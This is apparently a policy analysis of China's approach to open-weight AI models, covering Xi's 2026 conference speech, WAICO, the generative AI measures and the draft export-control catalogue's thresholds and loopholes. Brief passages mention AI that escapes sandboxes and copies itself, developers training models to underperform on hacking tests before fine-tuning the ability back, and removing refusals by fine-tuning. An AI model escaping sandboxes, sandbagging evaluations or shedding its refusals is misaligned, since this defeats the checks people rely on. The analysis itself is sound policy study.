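Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave the opening speech. According to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the first of his four points included a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was that AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use. Towards the end, he also asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

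Homeland Security Newswire describes this as support for open source "without conditions". That is literally true of Xi's words, but Webster thinks it is a mistake to read the first point without the second. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, when he called each a basis for the other, and China promised "equal emphasis" on both in its 2023 rules on generative AI. But Xi did not say in the speech what should happen when a company wants to publish a model that is both useful and dangerous.

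"Control" is also ambiguous in Chinese policy. In DigiChina's collection of short specialist comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati writes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's conference speech was the first known time he spoke specifically about losing control of AI, but she doubts that Chinese leaders share international safety researchers' worries about models that pursue their own goals.

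Two other contributors expect the speech to matter for safety. Xiaomeng Lu notes that Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety only in passing or at the end of their remarks, whereas Xi discussed it prominently. Kendra Schaefer predicts that China will keep supporting open source but will test models more before release and restrict what companies may publish. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October would impose such restrictions, but they were still a draft in early December.

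### What the state gains

Cheung and Wang first argue that open models suit China's own needs. A ministry that used an American company's API would send its data abroad and could lose the service at any time. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but the ministry would still depend on the company running it. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model on machines with no internet connection and fine-tune it on classified data. Banks and the armed forces can do the same. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026 that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

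This argument explains why the state wants Chinese organisations to have the weights, but it is a weaker reason for releasing them to the rest of the world. Alibaba could give the weights to the army privately. Public release mainly helps the thousands of hospitals, town governments and small companies that would otherwise have to negotiate for a copy.

#### Influence abroad

Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that foreign use has a larger benefit, because countries that adopt free Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own.

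Zhang is probably right about technical standards. A company that has built its software around Qwen has a reason to choose tools and chips that work well with Qwen. Companies can remove a model's political norms much more easily, as Perplexity did with R1 1776.

Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But open weights are poorly suited to this, because Beijing could withhold only future models, not the ones already released. That would still matter to a country whose companies need the newest version, and more so if Chinese companies also supplied its cloud services and chips.

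#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to Chinascope. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be headquartered. The UN secretary-general attended.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. They say WAICO mainly offers access to models. The comparison has a weakness, because a country has to apply for a loan, but anyone in Ghana or Peru can already download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. WAICO therefore has to offer members something more, such as training, hardware or help using the models.

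Xi promised some of this in his speech. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and would give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. China would also develop centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A thousand training places a year is not many for the whole developing world, and none of these pledges requires a Chinese company to publish weights.

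The organisation's main value to Beijing so far may be diplomatic. Zheng (2026) writes in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" as arguments for its vision of global governance. These arguments appeal to governments that can't afford American models and had little say in Western-led institutions. They also make it harder for Beijing to retreat from openness, since a ban on publishing strong models would embarrass it in front of the countries it has just recruited.

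WAICO may not have much influence. Schaefer says that China's earlier attempts to create bodies for governing technology were not especially successful, and she is waiting for a broader range of countries to join. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, questions China's promise to respect other cultures. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is developing with local government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities.

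### Which rules reach an open release

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

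Providers must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement applies to public chatbots.

The measures regulate services and don't mention weights, so the most natural reading is that uploading weights doesn't by itself require a filing or an assessment. The table shows how the measures apply to Kimi K3.

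| What happens | Do the 2023 measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot offers K3 to the public in China through its app | Yes, including filing and a security assessment |
| Moonshot uploads the weights | Probably not, because an upload is not a service |
| A company in Shanghai builds a public chatbot on the weights | Yes, and that company is responsible for its own service |
| A Chinese bank runs K3 for its staff | No |
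| A host in Virginia sells access to American customers | No |

The measures still influence how developers train open models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models that they also offer to the public in China, so they have a reason to train those models to satisfy the regulator. This is probably one source of the censorship that foreign users find in downloaded copies. A developer with no public service in China would not be under the same pressure.

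A model that has passed a security assessment may still be dangerous. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could do well on tests for all 31 and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. According to Lu, China concentrates on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands of the underlying models.

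That emphasis makes sense if the government's main fear is dissent. Webster thinks officials are confident they can control the internet at home. Someone in China could run an uncensored model privately, but to organise a protest they would have to reach people on platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. This surveillance is much less useful against a foreign criminal who uses a downloaded model to attack a Chinese hospital.

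#### The safety framework of 2025

Officials have identified the risks of open release, even though the measures don't deal with them. In September 2025, a month after the AI Plus plan, the national standards committee for cybersecurity published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The warning about harder repairs and "malicious models" comes from this framework, in which the committee also says that an open release spreads a model's flaws more widely.

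The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't break the law. But it suggests that Beijing supports open models with some awareness of how they could be misused. The government was asking universities to reward open-source work while its own standards committee was explaining how criminals could exploit the results.

### Standards and an AI law

Rules specifically for open models are at an early stage. By September 2026, a Chinese standards body had begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing these models, Homeland Security Newswire reports. The same article says the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, which suggests the ministry wants companies to check what they share.

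The new standard may be voluntary, as most Chinese standards are unless a law or regulator makes them compulsory. Even a voluntary standard could help with some of the problems that arise when a model passes from one party to another. It could include provisions for developers to publish test results with the weights, or for anyone who modifies a model to name the original. The standard was still being drafted, so it is not yet known whether it will include either provision.

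China also had no general AI law in August 2026. The State Council's annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The AI Plus plan uses the same phrase. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its article on AI supports research and calls for better monitoring of risks, but sets no test for publishing weights.

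In its five-year plan, the government promises further work on laws, filing and security assessments up to 2030. It also says it will explore rules for dividing rights and duties among developers, operators and users. Such rules could eventually settle whether DeepSeek bears any responsibility for a service that someone else builds on its weights, but the plan doesn't settle the question or set a deadline for doing so.

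Cheung and Wang explain that scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote another text, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, as a suggestion for future legislation. Neither the legislature nor the State Council had asked them to, but foreign readers can easily mistake the text for a government bill.

### Undecided or converging?

On 13 August 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published an analysis by Cheung and Wang. They think Beijing is converging on a tiered system in which companies could publish ordinary models freely, the strongest would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Four days later Webster published the opposite view, that the government wants both open models and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

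The evidence for tiers comes mostly from people who advise the government or explain its policies. Several legal scholars have proposed versions of the idea, and in late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, CCTV, presented it to a general audience. The account probably would not have done so if senior officials disliked the idea. But Cheung and Wang themselves say that scholars and party media are still discussing the system, and that it has not reached legislation.

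Official documents give some support to Cheung and Wang's proposed tiers. The AI Plus plan calls for "categorized and graded management" of AI, and the five-year plan also mentions grades. However, the five-year plan would grade the uses of a technology, while the proposed tiers would sort models by capability before anyone has used them. Under a system based on uses, regulators might check a medical chatbot closely and ignore the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

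Webster relies more on what the government has done. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but allowed all three, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. The mixed signals from different agencies also fit his reading. The industry ministry celebrates 10 billion downloads, the standards committee warns of malicious models, and the commerce ministry has drafted export controls. Still, his conclusion is hard to disprove, because official statements nearly always pair development with security, and probably would even after Beijing had made up its mind.

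The two readings are partly compatible. Officials may have settled on tiers without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be to enter the top one, which would still leave companies without a rule to follow. The readings differ mainly on what happens to the most dangerous models. Cheung and Wang expect the state to keep them in China. Webster thinks it might instead require companies to reduce the danger, for instance by removing certain training data, and then let them publish the models.

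Events since August partly support both views. Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' hacking abilities and published the weights in November, which is close to Webster's alternative, although neither company is known to have acted on an official order. The draft export controls are closer to Cheung and Wang's tiers, because the controls could keep some of the strongest models in China. Webster's account better describes the rules in force in early December 2026, when no published Chinese rule set a level of danger at which a developer had to keep its weights private.

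## Would the Chinese state stop the release of a dangerous model?

The Chinese government can probably stop a company from publishing a model whenever it wants to, but there is no public case of it doing so. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting some AI hacking technology, but the same proposal would let companies publish the weights of most of their strongest models after little more than filing a form. Officials could also miss a dangerous model, because the proposed limits are mostly based on size, computing and rankings, and each company decides whether they apply.

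### From scholars' proposals to a draft rule

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier system at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Cheung and Wang describe the tiers as follows.

1. Companies could publish basic, general-purpose technology after filing details with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished, or companies could open it only in a limited way.

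Chen's tiers depend on a technology's importance to the country, so a valuable model could enter the top tier even if it is harmless. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list based on danger. Under this proposal, the government would forbid companies to publish any model whose weights could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

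Taken literally, the rule on vulnerabilities would cover nearly every strong programming model. Z.ai used its AI to find more than 2,000 flaws in open-source software before it published GLM-5.3, and weaker models can find some too. Huang's list would therefore need a threshold to be workable.

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. Zhipu benefits from open release, and the argument doesn't cover DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which fits on one server and which attackers have used widely.

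The commerce ministry began writing a rule in the first half of 2026, according to an article republished in full by 凤凰网 from Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect, according to Graham Webster's newsletter *Here It Comes*. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

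Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting semiconductor companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

Webster suggested in the newsletter that readers watch for two signs of government pressure: a closed model from a company that used to publish its best work, and an open model with limits that the government had required. Something like both appeared in November, when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and Tencent and Moonshot published models with reduced hacking abilities, but none of the three companies is known to have acted on an order.

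Two lawyers who took part in the ministry's discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept revising the AI entries for several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. This probably made the draft more practical. It also gave the developers a chance to ask for an easy route for open releases, and the draft contains one.

### What Announcement No. 48 does

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, in which they proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, including 23 in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. They also required exporters to register any export of those technologies from that day. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, warns companies to distinguish the additions, which are only a draft, from the registration duty, which is already in force.

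Companies may never export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, but they can export restricted ones if they get a licence. This is according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 edition.

The official steps for an ordinary licence can take nine weeks, not counting negotiations with the foreign customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that a company must apply to its local commerce bureau before it begins serious negotiations. Local commerce and science officials have 30 business days to decide. If they approve, the company can sign a contract and apply for the licence, which takes the ministry up to 15 more business days.

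The draft would prohibit six of the AI technologies and restrict 17, by JT&N's count. The table, based on the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), summarises the main ones.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, above set thresholds, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software flaws, above set benchmarks |
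| Training data | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data" |
| Large models | – | Weights, source code and architecture of models above a limit for computing, size or ranking |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agents above set limits for planning, cooperation or tool use |
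| Other | Highly accurate deepfake checks for data that crosses China's border | Some chip designs, technology for very large computing clusters, voice recognition and translation |

Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft's hacking ban also covers AI that is good at escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The draft therefore goes beyond ordinary cybercrime and covers abilities that worry researchers who study loss of control.

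The entries on training data have little to do with a model's abilities. Core data are data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order. The entry on core data would bar a small, harmless model trained on them from leaving China, but could miss a far more dangerous model trained only on public data.

#### The registration duty

A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take control of it. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted by ITHome (2026). They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished.

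Registration is not a licence, and the ministry says the purpose is to learn what companies export and guard against potential risks. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration requirement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting information to decide what to license.

The listed cases don't mention publishing weights, but the case about licensing probably covers it, because an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. Akin thinks it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

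#### Has the final catalogue appeared?

The ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the announcement as a consultation draft on 3 December, more than two weeks after comments closed. The commerce ministry announced export controls on some legged robots on 30 November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*, but those controls are separate from the AI proposal.

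Judging by an earlier revision, the final text could take months and differ from the draft. The commerce ministry closed comments on that revision on 28 January 2023 (MOFCOM, *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知*, 2022) and published the final text on 21 December that year. In between, it cut the catalogue from 139 entries to 134. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ministry also narrowed or clarified some new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around October 2027, though the unusual registration duty suggests more urgency this time.

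### Which models would need a licence?

The draft would restrict a model's weights if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes this as if a model covered because of its size must also have been trained on important data. The law firms Akin and JT&N treat the data rule as separate and describe the three tests as alternatives.

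Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the size limit, but it may not reach the computing limit. That limit is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. By the same estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 95 billion active parameters would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach it. If Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens, as it reported for Qwen3, the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but it would have to use about four times as much computing as the original training to reach the limit.

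| Model | Total parameters | Above the size limit? | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | 175 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | 235 trillion |
| Hy4 | 770 billion | No | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | No | At least 1,040 trillion |

None of these models is likely to exceed the computing limit, because each uses only a small part of its network at a time. The largest ones exceed the size limit, which will matter more if Alibaba carries out its plan to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But V4.1-Flash is far below the size limit.

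The ranking test could apply to a smaller model, because Colville writes that it covers usage as well as intelligence. He writes that the ministry could draw on leaderboards such as OpenRouter's, where Chinese models do well. But a leaderboard can't rank a model that nobody outside the company has used. DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash on launch day, so there was no public ranking before the release. The test would work better for Moonshot and Tencent, which usually sell access to a model before publishing its weights.

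#### Four ways to offer Qwen4-Max abroad

If the draft takes effect unchanged and Alibaba wants to offer Qwen4-Max, which is still closed, to foreign customers, the legal result will depend on how Alibaba does it. The table is based on the ministry's explanation to two Xinhua reporters in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) and on JT&N's reading of it.

| What Alibaba does | Treatment under the draft |
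|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use an API that runs in China | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud in Virginia | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights privately to a German insurer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | An export, with an automatic licence |

Alibaba would need up to nine weeks of official review to give the weights to one known customer, such as an insurer, but could publish them to the whole world almost at once. Rules meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals would be stricter about publication, because an insurer is easier to identify than a member of the public who downloads the weights.

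The rule makes more sense as industrial policy. A private sale could give one foreign company Chinese technology that others don't have, whereas an open release supports the developer community that Beijing wants to build. The ministry says it chose automatic licences to support open-source innovation.

### Could a banned hacking ability still get out?

Companies can avoid the controls in two ways when they publish AI technology. They can get an automatic licence for a restricted technology, and nothing in the AI section of the catalogue applies to technology that is already public. The ministry says companies with an automatic licence can "basically" export as soon as they report, which Global Times translates as exports proceeding upon registration. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details. It is therefore unclear whether officials could refuse an automatic licence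 or ask for safety tests first.

If Moonshot finished a model whose hacking ability met the thresholds in the ban, it could not use an automatic licence, which Akin explains is only for restricted technologies. It also could not easily rely on the exclusion for public technology, because the model would not be public until Moonshot published the weights, and publishing them would be the export that the draft forbids. On the most natural reading, Moonshot would have to keep the weights in China.

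The exclusion could still matter after a leak or an illegal release. As Akin summarizes it, the exclusion covers any AI technology that has "entered the public domain" and doesn't require the release to have been lawful. If someone posted the banned weights online, Moonshot might face punishment, but other Chinese companies could argue that they were free to run the model abroad. The exclusion makes some sense, since an export ban can't recall the copies, but it means that the ban can prevent only the first release.

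The rules also leave a gap until the catalogue is final. A company can still publish such a model if it registers first, and the later ban would not apply to weights that are already public. A developer close to the thresholds therefore has a reason to publish early.

#### Finding flaws or attacking with them

The draft would ban technology for writing malicious code but only restrict technology for finding software flaws. JT&N explains that finding flaws has defensive as well as offensive uses. But a strong general-purpose model can both write malicious code and find flaws, and the developer judges which entry applies. The developer has an obvious interest in choosing the flaw-finding entry, because it could then publish with an automatic licence. JT&N advises companies to judge a technology by what it does rather than by the product's name.

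EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download. Z.ai is not known to have said whether the model would meet the thresholds for the ban, which would in any case come too late to stop the release of its weights.

Even a clear threshold is weaker for open weights, because a developer can train a model to perform worse at hacking, pass the test and publish the weights, and someone abroad can then fine-tune the ability back. Neither Akin nor JT&N mentions any requirement to test a model after fine-tuning. Still, the threshold gives developers a reason to leave hacking material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse.

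#### The gap in biology

Huang Li's list would have covered models that help people make biological weapons. The draft's biomedicine section bans the export of gain-of-function techniques, which give a pathogen new abilities, but none of the AI entries that Akin lists includes a test of a model's skill in biology.

A small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens might therefore need no licence. If a model with the same ability had 3 trillion parameters, its developer could publish it with an automatic licence. Officials might argue that such a model's answers amount to the banned techniques, but they would first have to know what the model could do.

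### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. This is the only public account of companies using the new procedure. ITHome repeated the claim the next day. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), an article first published by The Next Web, reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The Next Web had not verified Yuyuan Tantian's claim.

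The English article quotes the account as saying that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds as if officials had approved the models. The Chinese wording, 完成开源和海外授权使用, means that the companies completed the open-source release and overseas licensing. It doesn't mention approval, and the registration duty doesn't require any.

The account also doesn't name the models. DeepSeek's may have been the revised V4.1 Flash, which it launched on 17 October. If so, DeepSeek registered a model far below the limits for size and computing. It may have expected the ranking test or the entry on agents to apply, or it may have been cautious the day after a new rule appeared.

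In either case, the whole process took less than a week. That is good evidence that registration doesn't delay a release for long, and it makes a thorough government test of either model unlikely. Yuyuan Tantian also had a reason to present the procedure as easy, because it was responding to fears that China was about to block AI exports. It pointed out that the ministry had said more about what it would not control than about what it would.

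Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a more useful case. It is well above the size limit, and Moonshot published its weights in early November, so the duty to register presumably applied. Neither Moonshot nor the ministry is known to have said whether the company registered.

### What might make Beijing intervene?

Webster considered four possible triggers in August 2026, two months before the announcement. What has happened since helps to test his guesses.

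He thought dissent was an unlikely trigger, because the state already monitors the internet closely. If discontent grew too strong for the state to suppress, he added, the party would be in danger with or without AI. The draft fits this view, because none of the AI entries in Akin's list concerns models that criticise the party or help people get around censorship.

#### Cyberattacks

Webster found a cyber threat to China more plausible. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, other countries might also blame China, as they did over the Covid pandemic. But he saw reasons for officials to wait, because China was already vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, and a better open model would change the kind of danger more than the amount. He was also unsure whether anyone with the skill, computing power and motive to attack China was held back only by the lack of a stronger open model.

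The October announcement shows that hacking is at least one danger officials have in mind. When the ministry explained the AI controls, it began with technology that could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and warned about what might happen if "non-state actors" got hold of it.

Attacks on other countries have not had the same effect. Vapor Panda's campaign with a DeepSeek model began the day after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the draft. Tencent published Hy4 a week after the FBI warned that attackers were using DeepSeek's Flash models. That release is only weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent, because Hy4 was a different model with less training in hacking. But Beijing is not known to have restricted any release in response to the attacks. A serious attack on a Chinese hospital or power company would be a better test of what officials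 will tolerate.

#### Biological misuse

Webster thought that a laboratory demonstration might be enough to alarm China's leaders about biological or chemical weapons. But they might still allow a release if developers first removed dangerous material from the training data or strengthened refusals. If officials approved an open-weight model because of its stronger refusals, users could remove those refusals with a little fine-tuning. Models trained on filtered data held up for much longer in experiments.

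#### An accident in America first

Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an unexpected danger, American companies will probably encounter it first, because the best open Chinese models are about six months behind. Beijing could watch what happened, then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. By this fast-follower reasoning, officials could allow open releases without being careless.

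There has already been a partial test of the argument. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The commerce ministry was working on its draft around then, and by early July it had met Z.ai. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in late August, and Anthropic, a competitor, says that model has reached a similar hacking ability. The ministry's draft appeared about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 was published.

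More than four months of warning was enough time for officials to talk to the developer but not to propose a rule. They could have privately asked Z.ai to keep the weights closed. Perhaps they did not think GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough, or did not know how capable it was.

A more basic problem with the argument is that American companies keep their strongest models closed, so watching them does not show what happens when anyone can download such a model and remove its refusals. If a criminal misuses Claude, Anthropic can close the account before the damage spreads, and Beijing might conclude that the danger was small. A Chinese company could then publish a model with the same abilities and be unable to cut off criminals who had downloaded it.

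Beijing also depends on American companies to report their accidents promptly. If a Chinese model were the first to develop some dangerous skill, Beijing would have no earlier foreign case to learn from.

### Power, will and time

The Chinese state could almost certainly stop a release. The developers' managers and most of their staff presumably work in China, and Webster notes that officials could act through the law or by other means. The official grounds for banning an export include national security, the public interest and people's health or safety, according to MOFCOM's *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023). These grounds are broad enough to cover a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

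In 2020 the government added algorithms to the catalogue at short notice, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has in recent years mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production and which give it leverage over other countries, such as those for rare earths and battery materials. Keeping a model away from criminals would be a new use of the catalogue.

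A Chinese company may be able to avoid the export controls by having a foreign subsidiary train a model abroad and publish it there. The ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and the company could argue that none had. Officials could still put pressure on the parent company.

Beijing's willingness to stop a release is much less certain. The ministry made open publication one of the easiest ways to export a restricted model, and promised extra help for exports to members of China's new AI cooperation organisation. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so now. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the draft covers industries where China's advantage is growing, and that Beijing is signalling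 it will not stand still.

If they are right, the controls are at least partly a bargaining tool. Beijing might then hold back a harmless but valuable model during a trade dispute, yet automatically license a more dangerous one because it had no diplomatic use.

Officials' ability to recognise a dangerous model in time is the weakest of the three. A company can easily count a model's parameters and knows roughly how much computing it used, but assessing hacking ability requires skilled testing, and assessing biological ability requires it even more. Under the current duty, the developer classifies its own model, and many Chinese developers publish few safety results that an official could check. Even for an ordinary licence, local officials do the first review, and they may have no experience of testing AI for danger.

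Yuyuan Tantian correctly argues that governments can test a frontier model without being able to train one, because evaluation is much cheaper. The British and American institutes published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before Moonshot released the weights. China has laboratories that can do similar work, but neither Akin nor JT&N describes any role for them before a company gets an automatic licence.

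In the final catalogue, the ministry could require developers to submit the results of hacking and biology tests, including tests of a version that doesn't refuse requests, and wait two or three weeks before issuing the licence. This would be a small change for some companies, since Tencent already waited about that long with Hy4. It would be a bigger change for DeepSeek, which would have to give testers the model before launch day if it wanted to keep publishing weights that day.
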